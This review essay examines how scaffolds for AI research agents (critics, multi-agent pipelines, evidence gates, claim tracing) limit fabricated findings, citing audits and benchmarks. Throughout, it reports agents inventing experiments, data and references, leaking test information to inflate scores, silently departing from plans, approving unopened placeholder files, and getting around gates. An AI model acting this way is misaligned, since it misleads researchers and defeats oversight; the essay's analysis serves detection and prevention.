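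When a reviewer's comments lead to new experiments, the agent has an honest way to address them. ScientistTwo's rebuttal agent could test whether TabHarmony worked with another model, whereas a writing agent given the same request could only have claimed that it did. This removes one cause of fabrication, but the requested experiment may still crash or exceed the budget, and Chen and colleagues found that agents often invent results after a failed run. The scaffold therefore still needs a way to report failed experiments to the reviewer.

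Miyai and colleagues told the writing agent not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for something it did not have, but it still tended to fabricate unless it had enough real results to write about. They also gave it clear summaries of the real experiments, with the settings and outcome of each, and had a program turn the ablation results into finished tables, which greatly reduced copying errors.

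The two measures together helped but did not solve the problem. Miyai and colleagues generated six papers from each of three starting papers and had an expert choose the best of each six. When they compared the three chosen papers with the code and results, they found that at least two described additional experiments that were never run. The invented experiments were in the ablations and analysis, where a reader would be less likely to notice them than in the main results. Miyai and colleagues give no failure rates before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

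Miyai and colleagues also found that a higher score can go with more errors. For one starting paper, they chose a version that DeepReviewer, another automated reviewer, had scored 6. Two other versions had scored 6.25 and 6.5, but the team read them and found more false numbers and claims than in the chosen version. This is only one set of papers, but it is direct evidence against letting a text reviewer choose the best version.

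During revision, the writing agent also sometimes changed an author's name in a reference or cited a paper that doesn't exist. The developers then made it retrieve each new reference from Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers, and cite only from a list of verified entries. None of the three final papers cited a nonexistent work, although some citations were irrelevant. The fix worked better than the ban on invented experiments, probably because the scaffold could supply a real reference whenever the agent needed one, but not a missing experiment.

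The experiments had a similar problem with benchmark scores. Jr. AI Scientist revises its code up to 50 times until it beats the original method. One task was to separate images of familiar classes from images of unfamiliar ones. The coding agent often normalised its scores within each batch of images, but every batch in this benchmark contains either only familiar or only unfamiliar classes, so the normalisation used information that the method should not have had. This improved the benchmark score but made the result invalid. Miyai and colleagues say that an expert would recognise the mistake immediately.

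### Agents that grade themselves

ResearchArena's agents review their own work. Zhang and colleagues report the average change in self-scores per revision round at each stage, and how often the scores rose.

| Agent | Ideation | Experiments | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +2.1 (rose in 100% of rounds) | +2.2 (88%) | 0.0 (43%) |
| Codex | +0.4 (35%) | +2.0 (78%) | +1.5 (64%) |
| Kimi Code | +3.0 (100%) | +2.2 (91%) | +1.6 (61%) |

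Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-refinement works for ideas and experiments but has little effect on writing. Their figures only partly support this. Claude Code's writing scores did not improve on average and fell in 23% of rounds. But Codex and Kimi Code raised their scores by about 1.5 points at the writing stage, and Codex's ideas barely improved.

At the experiment stage, a higher score may reflect real work, because the agent can change its code and run it again. Zhang and colleagues attribute the length of some of Claude Code's runs, which lasted more than 40 hours, to these loops. At the writing stage, a revision can correct a mistake or add a result that the draft left out, but it can also just make the paper sound better.

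We can't tell from the scores which of these happened. Codex and Kimi Code raised their own scores for experiments and writing by nearly the same amounts, although far more of Kimi Code's finished papers didn't match their artifacts.

Codex was also the strictest reviewer of the three, and Kimi Code the most lenient. An agent that grades leniently is more likely to accept its own work and skip a revision that a stricter reviewer would have demanded.

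### Criticism without new evidence

A more elaborate reviewer might do better than an agent that criticises its own draft. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026) tested this on claims about the research literature. Its system, VerifyAgent, retrieves papers on a hypothesis and has three roles argue about what they show. An advocate looks for support, a skeptic looks for problems, and an arbitrator decides the status of each claim. The paper compared this system with a single critic that reviewed the claims in one pass, using the same model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, for both.

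An automatic audit found a hallucination rate of 21.7% for VerifyAgent and 25.9% for the single critic. With only 38 runs in one group and 34 in the other, this difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.613). Given the reported standard errors, VerifyAgent could have lowered the rate by as much as about 21 percentage points or raised it by as much as about 12. The audit also compared claims with short quotations from abstracts, so it does not show how well a debate would catch invented experimental results.

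VerifyAgent is designed to repeat the debate until the claims stop changing. After each round it asks the user about whatever is still in dispute, but in this test the user was a program that always answered that it had no further context. In 36 of the 40 runs the claims did not change, and the system stopped after one round. Eze also ran versions with a fixed number of rounds. More than 30% of claims were left unresolved in 87.5% of runs with one round and 85.0% of runs with three rounds, which took 2.4 times as many calls to the model.

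## The case for splitting the work among several agents

Adding a critic already splits the work between an agent that writes and one that raises objections. Many scaffolds go further and give planning, coding, checking and writing to separate agents.

One reason to split a project among agents is that an agent tends to confirm its own work. If it planned an experiment, ran it and wrote it up, its context still contains its earlier reasoning, including any mistakes, when it checks the result. *AGON* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) cites a benchmark, DeployBench, on which agents failed 154 times. In 97 of those failures, the agent stopped on its own after testing its work against a weaker target than the task required.

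The other reason to split the work is that a long run can fill a language model's context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. The scaffold then replaces older parts with a summary, and details are lost. In the six-day trials described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. Sun and colleagues saw coding agents choose settings without consulting the plan. They also saw writing agents read only the latest logs and lose track of the original hypothesis.

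Using separate agents should help with both fabrication and shallow work. A separate checker starts without the history of the run, and each agent needs only the material for its own job. Developers can also use a different model for the checker.

It is less clear how much harm lost context does. During the six-day trials, a software bug forced the scaffold to reset the agent's session 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The two runs still failed in much the same ways. Because they covered different questions, this is only weak evidence that shorter contexts would not have prevented either failure.

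### Two ways to divide a project

Sun and colleagues built Agon, which moves a project through a fixed pipeline of stages for ideas, proposals, experiments and papers, each with its own specialists. In the experiment stage, a scientist agent plans the next runs and interprets the results. Coder agents write the code and run it on remote servers. An auditor then examines the plan, code and results, checks whether the reported results are real, and sends its findings to the scientist.

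The agents communicate mainly through files. One file holds the current state of the experiments and the argument they are meant to support. When the scientist considers the work ready, a reviewer judges the whole workspace and passes it or sends it back. A writer then turns the state file and the workspace into a manuscript.

The alternative is an orchestrator with subagents. In the six-day trials, one main agent kept responsibility for the research question throughout and decided when to hand a task to a subagent, which worked separately and reported back. This is more flexible than a pipeline, and one agent always keeps track of the whole project. However, the orchestrator may see only the subagent's report and not the work behind it. It also has to think of delegating. When an approach failed, the orchestrators could have asked a subagent with a clean context to start from scratch, but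 they rarely did.

### What the comparisons measured

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with two ways of splitting the work. The task was to improve a script that trains a small language model. A change was kept only if the trained model became better at predicting text it had not seen. Each training run lasted 300 seconds in one set of experiments and 600 in another. All three designs could consult a shared record of what had worked and what had failed.

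| Design | How a round works | Training runs per round |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One worker proposes a change | Up to 1 |
| Subagents | Three workers propose changes separately, and a coordinator tries to merge them if more than one helps | Up to 4 |
| Agent team | Three experts take six turns editing one shared script, and an engineer attempts a repair if it crashes | Up to 2 |

With 300-second runs, the subagents found seven improvements in 50 rounds and the team found three. The single agent made moderate progress at first, then levelled off. The subagents also had the lowest crash rate. In the team, each expert edited code that another had just changed, so missing imports and incompatible dimensions accumulated.

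Over several rounds, though, the subagents' improvements kept shrinking the same part of the network. The team made more varied changes, and one of its patches altered the attention pattern, the learning-rate schedule and an embedding table together. Shen, Yi and colleagues conclude that teams may suit complex changes better, but they base this on a few examples.

The subagents may lead simply because they had more attempts. Three workers could train up to 150 candidates in 50 rounds, while the team normally trained at most one per round. Seven successes in 150 attempts would be a slightly lower rate than three in 50. Some proposals failed before training, so there were fewer actual attempts, but counting improvements per round clearly favours the subagents. The coordinator and the engineer also used GLM-4.7, while the single agent used GLM-4.6V.

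*AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between a team of agents and Autoresearch, a single agent with the same model and the same computing budget for experiments. The team has three analyst agents that propose experiments and six that run them, with no central planner. Agents post proposals to a shared forum, where other agents criticise them before any computing time is used.

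On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, the team reached an average leaderboard percentile of 74.4, compared with 66.1 for the single agent. The 8.3-point gap is only slightly larger than the standard errors of the two averages (6.2 and 7.4 points). On a language-model training task, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a loss that the single agent reached after 65.

This is better evidence that a team can search more efficiently, but splitting the work may not account for all of the gain. Gao and colleagues matched the computing power used for experiments, but nine agents in discussion probably make more calls to the model than one agent does. Their system also retests small improvements with a second random seed before accepting them, which a single agent could do too.

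Shen, Yi and colleagues recorded the model's loss and whether each proposal ran, and Gao and colleagues reported task performance. Neither group audited a manuscript for false claims, so neither comparison measures integrity. The crash rates may matter indirectly, because Chen and colleagues found that fabrication often followed a failed run, but agents in a design that crashes less often could still misreport successful runs.

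### Five misreports, all caught

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provides the best evidence that splitting the work can keep false results out of a paper. The researchers read the agents' raw model calls and all their committed code, and found five cases in which a subagent invented or misrepresented a result. The orchestrator discovered all five, and none reached the final papers, which the reviewers rejected for other reasons.

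The researchers had instructed the orchestrator to double-check its subagents' work. They report no run without that instruction, so the split may have helped only because of it. A fair test would run the same model on the same questions with and without subagents, each with and without the instruction, and count the false results in the finished papers.

The split may have created some of these errors, because a subagent has to describe its work to the orchestrator and can make a mistake each time it does. An agent that runs an experiment itself has the output in its context, but it could still misreport the result in the paper, and no other agent would be there to notice.

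Instructions alone have often failed to change what agents do. Chen et al. and Miyai et al. both told agents not to invent results, but the agents still did. In the six-day trials, the orchestrators ignored several other instructions. But agents may find it easier to follow an instruction to check a result than a ban on fabrication, because they can check by opening a file or rerunning a script.

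Five cases are also too few to estimate the catch rate reliably. An orchestrator that caught only 60% of misreports would catch all five about 8% of the time. And the researchers could count only the misreports they recognised themselves.

### Thirty empty files

Agon's auditor was similarly instructed to check whether reported results were real, but it missed a failure that anyone who opened the files could have seen. The account comes from a case study that Agon itself wrote, which Sun and colleagues include to show what the system can do. Over 146 rounds of planning, coding and auditing, Agon worked on a router that chooses which of several pretrained robot-control models to use for a task.

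Agon's auditor was useful for much of the project. The first 22 rounds ran without one, after the scientist had recorded that no audit was needed. By the end of those rounds, 19 test configurations had a success rate of zero, and nobody had investigated why. Once the developers added an auditor, it found serious problems in nearly every report and stopped all work four times.

The developers had also required six metrics to each pass a threshold for statistical significance before the paper was written. The auditor reported that the best design had been found and that the data had passed its checks, so the project moved on to writing. But the more than thirty metrics files for that design contained only placeholders, and none of the six thresholds had been met. The auditor had confirmed that the folders existed and that the number of files was right, but had not opened any of the metrics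 files.

According to the case study, each role relied on another. The coder marked the empty files as complete. The scientist accepted the auditor's verdict, the auditor treated the threshold as the reviewer's job, and the writer assumed that the scientist had verified the results. By the time the developers discovered the problem the next morning, a manuscript already existed.

They then gave a single model of similar ability a snapshot of the project and told it only that it was taking over and should decide the next step. The model read the audit report, opened the metrics files and found that the results did not meet the conditions.

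The test does not establish the case study's conclusion that such a check happens when one agent is responsible for everything. The single model had not run the project. It came to the files with an empty context, which is the advantage that separate agents are supposed to provide. Unlike the auditor's assignment, its assignment covered the whole project, and this may be why it looked further. Kimi Code also handled whole projects alone in ResearchArena, and most of its papers did not match their artifacts, so sole responsibility evidently does not guarantee that an agent checks its own files.

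The case study also contradicts itself, so its details deserve some caution. It reports that none of the 105 audits gave a clean pass, yet it describes one that cleared the data and called for no further experiments. Sun and colleagues do support the main point in the body of their paper, where they mention a manuscript drafted around invalid metrics files and describe a gap between roles that leaves no agent responsible for a check.

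### When the code departs from the plan

A failure in the same project shows how a real result can mislead the next agent. The router was supposed to choose only among weaker models, to test whether a combination of them could beat the strongest model. But the coder's implementation included a fallback to the strongest model whenever the router's confidence was low. This raised the success rates, and for weeks the scientist reported the increase as progress.

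The figures came from real runs, but the runs addressed a different question. A developer noticed that the figures were implausibly high and traced them to the fallback. The coder's first fix removed one route to the strongest model but left another, so the developers had to read the code themselves to make sure none remained. They discarded about ten rounds of work.

Sun and colleagues describe this as a wider pattern. When a coder runs into an obstacle, it often simplifies the method instead of fixing the cause and does not tell the scientist. The scientist then interprets the results as if the coder had followed the plan.

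The same thing can happen between the coder and the writer. A writer that receives the plan and a table of results will describe the plan. Any shortcut in the code then becomes a false statement in the paper, even if no agent invents anything.

Meng and colleagues measured how often papers and code diverge in four systems, including AutoResearchClaw and the AI Scientist-v2. AutoResearchClaw divides the work into many roles. Sun and colleagues count 78 in its prompts, compared with 18 in Agon. Several agents debate its hypotheses, and its executor repairs failed runs and decides whether to refine or abandon an approach.

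Across the four systems, the number of papers whose method section matched the code ranged from 3 to 12 out of 15 (20% to 80%). The check was fairly lenient, since papers could leave out details and failed only if they described a fundamentally different algorithm. Dividing the work among specialists does not ensure that the writer knows what the coder built.

In ScientistOne, the writer receives the solution code along with the experiment log and the verified scores. The method matched the code in 14 of its 15 papers. This is consistent with access to the code helping, but ScientistOne also checks its drafts for unsupported claims, so access may explain only part of the difference. ScientistTwo also suggests that access to the code helps, since its method sections did not all match the code until an agent had compared the two.

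### What a handoff has to carry

An agent that receives only a summary can be misled by errors in it. Agon's scientist often read a summary table of completed tests instead of the result files. When the coder failed to add a finished test to the table, the scientist concluded that the test had never run. An auditor therefore needs access to the result files, and a writer needs access to the code. They also need to open these files, because Agon's auditor had access to the metrics files but didn't open them.

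Agents have to pass on the requirements along with the results. If Agon's auditor had written the measured value of each of the six metrics next to its threshold, the placeholders would have been obvious. The developers had also asked for four lines of research that no agent carried out. Agon kept such instructions in the state file, which the agents rewrote as the project went on, so an update could erase them without anyone noticing. Keeping the instructions in a file that the agents can read but not edit would prevent this.

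A coder should also report what it changed from the plan and which runs failed. It may leave something out, as Agon's coder did with the fallback, so another agent has to compare the code with the plan before the scientist interprets the results. The scaffold must assign that comparison to a particular role, because otherwise each agent can treat it as another agent's job.

Some of these checks do not need an agent. A short program could reject files that contain placeholders and block the writing stage until all six metrics pass. Sun and colleagues suggest automated checks of file contents as a possible substitute for human supervision, and they had none when the auditor approved the empty files. Merging all the roles into one agent would remove the handoffs, but also the independent auditor and the coders' ability to run experiments in parallel.

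Nobody has yet measured how much improving handoffs would reduce false claims. Researchers could start with Agon's snapshot, giving the auditor the same files many times, sometimes with its original instructions and sometimes with a requirement to copy each measured value next to its threshold. They could then count how often it approves the project with each version.

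## The case for tying claims to recorded runs

A short program would have caught the thirty empty metrics files that Agon's auditor never opened. Some developers extend this kind of automatic check to every claim. Their scaffold blocks a claim until a recorded run supports it, rather than asking a model whether the claim is true. This rule is called an evidence gate, and the recorded link from a claim to the run, file or source behind it is called the claim's provenance.

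Gates have a clear advantage over instructions. Agents often ignore a ban on invented results, but a program applies its rule to every claim, including the last one in a long run, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it. A gate can also remove the reward for inventing evidence. If Jr. AI Scientist's scaffold had deleted every ablation without a recorded run, its writer would have gained nothing by inventing ablations.

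How well this works depends on what the gate accepts as support. Some gates check only that a run finished or a file exists, while others trace each number in the paper to a line in a log.

### Code that runs and files that exist

The simplest check is whether the code ran without an error and produced the expected files. It takes almost no effort and catches an agent that reports work without doing any, but it doesn't show that the files contain real results.

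*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers. The agents had to write all the code themselves and save their output as data files in a set format. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced each paper, so an automated grader could compare the agents' numbers with known values. The paper tested Codex and another coding agent, OpenCode, which it ran with five different models.

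| Agent and model | Followed instructions and delivered the required output | Accuracy of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 92% | 21% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 90% | 16% |
| OpenCode, Minimax 2.7 | 86% | 10% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 84% | 9% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 81% | 11% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 67% | 11% |

A scaffold that checked only for the required files would have passed much of this work. Some of the gap between the columns comes from agents that implemented formulas incorrectly or could not debug their simulations, not from dishonesty. But Qiu and colleagues also found agents fabricating data to satisfy the format requirements, which a check for existence and format would not catch.

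A check like this may even encourage fabrication. An agent whose simulation doesn't work can still produce the required data file by inventing its contents, and in the *MLR-Bench* logs, fabrication often followed a failed run. The scaffold therefore needs to accept a report of failure as a valid outcome.

Rerunning the code is a stronger check than looking for its output, because it shows whether the code produces the reported numbers. It still would not catch the ResearchArena paper whose benchmark figures were constants in the script, since those figures would come out the same every time.

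### Mandatory logs

A log records what a run did, including its settings, output and errors. A log by itself doesn't stop an agent from fabricating results, but without one, neither a program nor a person can trace a number back to its source.

ResearchArena required logs for every experiment, and many of its papers still did not match their artifacts. The files helped the inspectors find these errors, but the requirement did not prevent them.

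How results get into the log also matters, because an agent that types its results into a file can make them up. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a scaffold that instead sends results to MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking experiments. MLflow gives each run an identifier and stores its status, metrics and files, so the scaffold can look up a run without relying on the agent's account of it. But the agent still writes the code that sends the metrics, and that code could send an invented number.

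Neither system shows how much logging helps by itself. ResearchArena imposed the same logging rule on all its agents, and Chen's experiment introduced required logging and a gate at the same time. Measuring the effect of logging would require comparing two versions of an agent that differ only in whether they have to keep logs.

### EviBound's two gates

EviBound has one gate before a run and another after it. Before the run, the agent writes a contract that lists the run's identifier, the metrics it will record and the files it will produce. This first gate, the approval gate, rejects contracts with missing fields, metrics that a program can't check, or placeholders such as "TBD". Three reviewing agents must also approve the contract, each with a confidence of at least 0.7, so the gate relies partly on the judgment of language models.

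The verification gate is a program. After the run, it checks MLflow to confirm that the run exists, that it finished and that all the promised files are there. If the contract sets ranges for the metrics, the program also checks that the logged values fall within them. Only tasks that pass go into the report. When a gate blocks a task, the agent gets at most two retries at that stage.

Chen tested three versions of the system on eight small tasks, running each task once with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The first version had prompts for self-criticism but no gates, and all eight of its claims of success counted as false. With only the verification gate, two of eight counted as false, and with both gates none did. The eight tasks took 26 minutes with the gates and 24 without them.

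The fall from 100% to 0% is less impressive than it looks, because the verification gate checks the same thing the metric measures. Chen counts a claim as false if the evidence for it is missing from MLflow, so a version that enforces the gate will score close to 0% by design. The first version did not have to use MLflow, so an agent that did the work but never logged it there would also have counted as making a false claim.

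The middle figure has a different problem, because it counts two claims as false even though the verification gate blocked both. One run logged only five of its eight promised metrics, and the other used a placeholder as its run identifier. Chen defines a false claim as one that the system marks as verified although its evidence fails the check. Neither case fits that definition, so the verification gate alone also reached 0%. The approval gate's benefit was catching the faulty contracts before the agent spent time on the runs.

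The approval gate also made the full system block a chart-export task because its contract contained placeholder values. The version without the gate had completed the same task and passed verification. Chen counts this as a correct block, but it kept the full system from producing the chart.

An agent can also satisfy a gate by promising less. When the approval gate rejected the contract with eight metrics, the agent cut it to five and passed. The cut was honest, because the training code did not record the other three, but this kind of gate can reduce false claims while making the experiment less thorough. EviBound also sends a task back for a revised contract if a metric falls outside its agreed range. If the revision only widens the range to include the failed result, that result will pass.

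The verification gate does not compare the log with the report's text. In Chen's introductory example, a system claims 94.3% accuracy when its metrics file has 76.2%. As Chen describes it, the gate would check whether 76.2% is within the contract's range, but the report could still claim 94.3%.

EviBound is a useful design for a gate, but its results are weak evidence of how often gates prevent false findings. Chen ran each task only once, arguing that this is enough because a run identifier either exists or it doesn't. A result with two possible outcomes can still vary, though. MLflow will always return the same result for the same run, but the agent may behave differently the next time. The paper also describes its tasks inconsistently. The third task is loading a dataset in one list, training on handwritten digits in another, and recovering from an import error in the appendix.

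### When a gate blocks too much

If a gate is too strict, the agent may never get to report a correct result. *Vestrum* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how often this happens. It describes a program, also called Vestrum, that reads an agent's failed runs, proposes changes to the existing scaffold, and keeps those that improve results on development tasks. The tasks include programming and answering questions about long records, but not writing research papers. The paper lists both the checks that the program dropped and those it kept.

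The task closest to research is UltraHorizon, in which an agent explores a simulated environment and must work out its hidden rules. One gate withheld the agent's answer until the log contained enough distinct observations. It blocked the answer in every development episode, and the average score was 26.7, compared with 36.7 without the gate.

Another gate checked the agent's proposed rules against the logged observations. With the gate's first version, the agent submitted an answer in only two of six episodes, because it could not write rules that the gate would accept. Once the agent also had tables of its observations, it submitted answers in five of six, but a clean rerun gave the same average score with and without the gate. Parashar and colleagues quote a note from their development record: "verification rejects, it cannot identify." A gate can reject a wrong rule, but the agent still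 needs enough evidence to find a better one.

Vestrum eventually kept a version of this gate that replays every logged observation against the draft rule and blocks an answer at most three times. The gate came with a notebook of observations for each rule and a plan for collecting more. When Parashar and colleagues switched off the replay in the final tests, the average score fell from 70.8 to 64.1, with drops in all three sets of episodes. So a gate can help when the agent has usable records and some way to get past it.

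The programming tasks show how a gate can have no effect. One version of the scaffold required the agent to fill in a ledger before it first wrote to a file, and did no better than Claude Code alone. Vestrum kept a different gate, which blocked the first edit on repair tasks until the agent had written down what the code must preserve and created a script to test it. During development this gate never blocked an edit, because the instructions already told the agent to do both. On two tasks the agent edited files through scripts, which did not trigger the gate. Research agents can get around checks in a similar way, for example by moving an unsupported number from a table, where a program checks it, into a sentence or a figure.

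Parashar and colleagues also found that checking a result before it was used worked better than checking after the agent had finished. On a benchmark about long records of tool use, one check compared each note with its source as the agent wrote the note, and repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined. An auditor that reviewed the finished answers rewrote 82 of 120, correcting 5 wrong answers and making 9 correct ones wrong. On a conversation benchmark, a similar auditor corrected 2 answers and made 6 correct ones wrong.

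These counts are too small to be conclusive. If an auditor were equally likely to fix or break an answer, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 15 would occur about 13% of the time. The tests also used small models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. On the conversation benchmark, a version with two auditors checking finished answers scored slightly higher over whole runs than the version Vestrum kept (82.2% against 80.3%).

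The programming tests show that an agent should not supply the evidence for its own gate. When agents wrote and graded their own tests, some used the code's formula to get the expected answer, and others blamed failures on the test. A gate that accepted such tests as evidence would have passed faulty code.

### Tracing each claim as the agent writes it

EviBound checks whole tasks, but a research paper makes dozens of separate claims. In ScientistOne, Meng and colleagues try to link each claim to evidence, and they require a different kind for each type of claim. A citation needs a real publication that matches the paper's description of it, a number needs a recorded output, and a description of the method needs matching code. A conclusion must follow from other supported claims.

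The tracing begins with the literature. The system starts from two to four papers and follows their references and citations through Semantic Scholar to collect between 2,000 and 5,000 candidates. It reads about 100 of them in full and takes notes. The writer then cites works the system has retrieved, so it doesn't have to recall references from memory.

The agent keeps a log during the experiments, and a separate program scores its solutions. After the search, the system selects the highest-scoring solution that wasn't flagged for breaking the task's rules and runs ablations on it.

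A model first drafts an outline of the paper, tagging every factual claim with its evidence, such as a line in the log, an entry in a score file or an ablation result. A program then checks that each cited file exists, that the main score matches the selected run, and that figures for rival methods either come from the literature notes or are labeled as estimates. If too few claims have support, the system abandons the paper.

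A program of this kind can't catch some faults, so a critic model looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims and missing comparisons. Another model call rewrites the outline to deal with the problems that the program and the critic found, and drops or softens claims that lack support. The system repeats these steps for up to two rounds and stops early if no problems remain or their number stops falling.

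A model then writes the paper from the checked outline, one section at a time. This can introduce new errors, because a paraphrase may change a claim's meaning or a sentence may get the wrong citation. The model therefore tags each sentence that contains a number or citation, and a claim verifier checks the draft again. The verifier compares each number with the tagged line of the log and a few lines on either side, and accepts a difference of up to 5%. For citations, a language model judges whether the abstract of the cited paper supports the sentence. The verifier also compares the wording of claims about methods with the log.

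The system deletes claims that have no source and rewrites or removes those that fail. It finalises a draft only when no serious violations remain. It removes the tags from the finished paper, so a reader has to check the system's records to see where a number came from.

ScientistOne is thus only partly a gate. Programs check the numbers, but language models judge citations and exaggeration. The verifier also misses some claims that contain no number. Meng and colleagues found that it had let through phrases such as "near-optimal" in the versions that an automated reviewer rejected.

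### The audit of five systems

Meng and colleagues ran ScientistOne and four other systems three times on each of five optimisation problems, then audited the 75 resulting papers with four checks. All five systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the differences between them cannot be due to the model.

The first check compares the paper's main score with the result of rerunning the code. Because some results vary between runs, the auditors run the evaluation five times and allow a difference of 1% or three standard deviations, whichever is larger. The check excludes the hardware-dependent problem, which leaves 12 papers per system.

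The second check looks for solutions that break the task's rules, for instance by exploiting the scoring program. Five language-model judges read the code, and a violation counts if at least three find it. The third check looks up each reference in several academic databases. The fourth uses language-model judges to compare the method section with the code, allowing for omitted details.

People confirmed every failure the first three checks found and a sample of the fourth check's judgments, so the failures are mostly real. But Meng and colleagues say the checks certainly missed others.

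| System | Scores reproduced | Rule violations | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |

DeepScientist is a single agent that runs on Codex and has separate instructions for coding and writing. AI-Researcher divides the work among agents for the literature survey, coding and writing. The other two systems were the AI Scientist-v2 and AutoResearchClaw, which also reproduced only 5 of 12 scores.

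The column for rule violations makes ScientistOne look slightly better than it was. One task was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. AI-Researcher's solution moved values into the wrong columns, which raised the score but ruined the data. Meng and colleagues report that one DeepScientist solution and one ScientistOne solution used the same exploit. Only two of the five judges objected to DeepScientist's solution and only one to ScientistOne's, so neither counted as a violation. With consistent judging, all three systems would have had at least one violation.

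Meng and colleagues also used ScientistOne's tags to check the other numbers in its papers. The verifier found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 (98.1%) to the log. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the verifier, such as treating the "80" in "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. Meng and colleagues found at most four real errors among the 12.

The 98.1% is hard to interpret because the system's own verifier produced it, after the system had used the same kind of check to correct its drafts. The check is also lenient. With a 5% tolerance, a claimed accuracy of 83% would pass if the logged accuracy was 80%, and in machine learning those three points can be a new method's entire improvement over an old one.

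The audit suggests that this leniency matters. Across the systems, Meng and colleagues confirmed 13 cases in which the paper and the rerun measured the same thing but gave different values. The gap was within 5% in nine of them, and the paper consistently reported the better value. A verifier with this tolerance could pass most such errors. ScientistOne separately checks its main score, but not all of its other results.

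### How much of the difference comes from tracing

The evidence is strongest for references. ScientistOne and the AI Scientist-v2 both take references from a database, and neither invented any. AutoResearchClaw also retrieves its references, and its three faulty entries were all copies of one mistitled paper in a list that comes with the software. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from memory. AI-Researcher invented 9% of its references, including one credited to "John Doe", and DeepScientist invented 21%.

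DeepScientist also shows that an agent can ignore an instruction that no gate enforces. Its agent was instructed to look up references in academic databases and had the tools to do so, but the logs of all 15 writing sessions contain no such lookups.

This fits the results for ScientistTwo and Jr. AI Scientist, whose final papers cited no nonexistent work once their scaffolds looked up the references. The number of references in the ScientistOne audit is uncertain. Meng and colleagues count 337 in one table, but another table gives an average of 55 per paper, or about 830 in total. This discrepancy probably doesn't affect the result, because all the references came from the same database. But a real paper can still fail to support the sentence that cites it, and the audit did not check for that.

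Tracing may have made little difference to whether scores could be reproduced. DeepScientist doesn't trace its claims, yet its scores reproduced in 11 of 12 cases, one fewer than ScientistOne's. The one failure was a paper that treated a cost as something to maximise. All of ScientistTwo's scores reproduced, which Nam and colleagues attribute to instructions requiring self-contained scripts. Some of AutoResearchClaw's failures came from scripts that depended on missing files. Making sure code runs outside the agent's workspace could therefore provide much of the benefit that tracing appears to have here.

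The results for methods are mixed. ScientistOne did far better than DeepScientist, with methods that matched its code in 14 of 15 papers. But AI-Researcher, which has no comparable tracing, managed 12 of 15, and chance could easily explain the difference between 12 and 14.

ScientistOne's one mismatch shows a weakness in its method check. The paper described a solver guided by a language model and an evolutionary search, but the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. DeepScientist made a similar mistake when it described a simple load-balancing program as an evolutionary search over 27 generations. Both papers may have described how the agent found the program rather than what the program does. If so, the verifier would have to read the code to catch the error, because the experiment log records the search and would match the method section.

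Meng and colleagues designed both ScientistOne and the audit around the same standard. This matters more for methods, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the papers and also served as the judge, than for scores and references, which anyone can check by rerunning the code or searching a database. The tasks are also well suited to tracing, since each has a fixed scoring program and a single main result.

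The comparison may also be unfair to the other systems, none of which was designed for these tasks. Meng and colleagues had to change 19 source files in AI-Researcher and rerun 6 of its 15 attempts. They also repaired four of its papers by hand, in some cases because the bibliography was damaged. They disclose all this and advise readers not to treat the audit as a definitive ranking.

The main limitation is that Meng and colleagues compared whole systems. They varied the size of ScientistOne's search, but never removed the tags, the critic or the claim verifier. ScientistOne also reads more literature than the other systems and gives its writer the solution code, so these features could have contributed as much to its results as tracing did.

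There is still some reason to think the combination helps. On each of the four checks, at least one system without ScientistOne's tracing matched or nearly matched ScientistOne, but none did so on all four. DeepScientist's scores were reproducible, but it invented a fifth of its references. AI-Researcher described its methods fairly accurately but did worse on scores and references.

The audit does not compare the systems on the rest of the numbers in a paper. Only ScientistOne recorded where each number came from, so Meng and colleagues could not calculate the same rate for the other systems. A person could have traced a sample of those systems' numbers by hand. Without such a sample, the audit can't show how much the tags improved on ordinary writing.

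## The case that the model matters more than the scaffold

All five systems in that audit ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the audit did not test other models. Some researchers think changing the model would help more than any change to the scaffold. The model decides which experiment to run, how to read the result and what to write, and a scaffold can check only some of those decisions. On this view, most scaffold remedies are also temporary, because developers add a gate or a critic to address a fault that the next model may not have.

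### Dividing the credit

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of an agent's success comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. They built tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mainly require the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others require it to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in two scaffolds each, for more than 25,000 runs in total.

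Both scaffolds are simple loops in which the model picks a tool, the scaffold runs it, and the output goes back to the model. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool call as one stream of text, which the scaffold has to parse. In the other scaffold, tool calling, the model's interface returns the tool's name and settings in a structured form.

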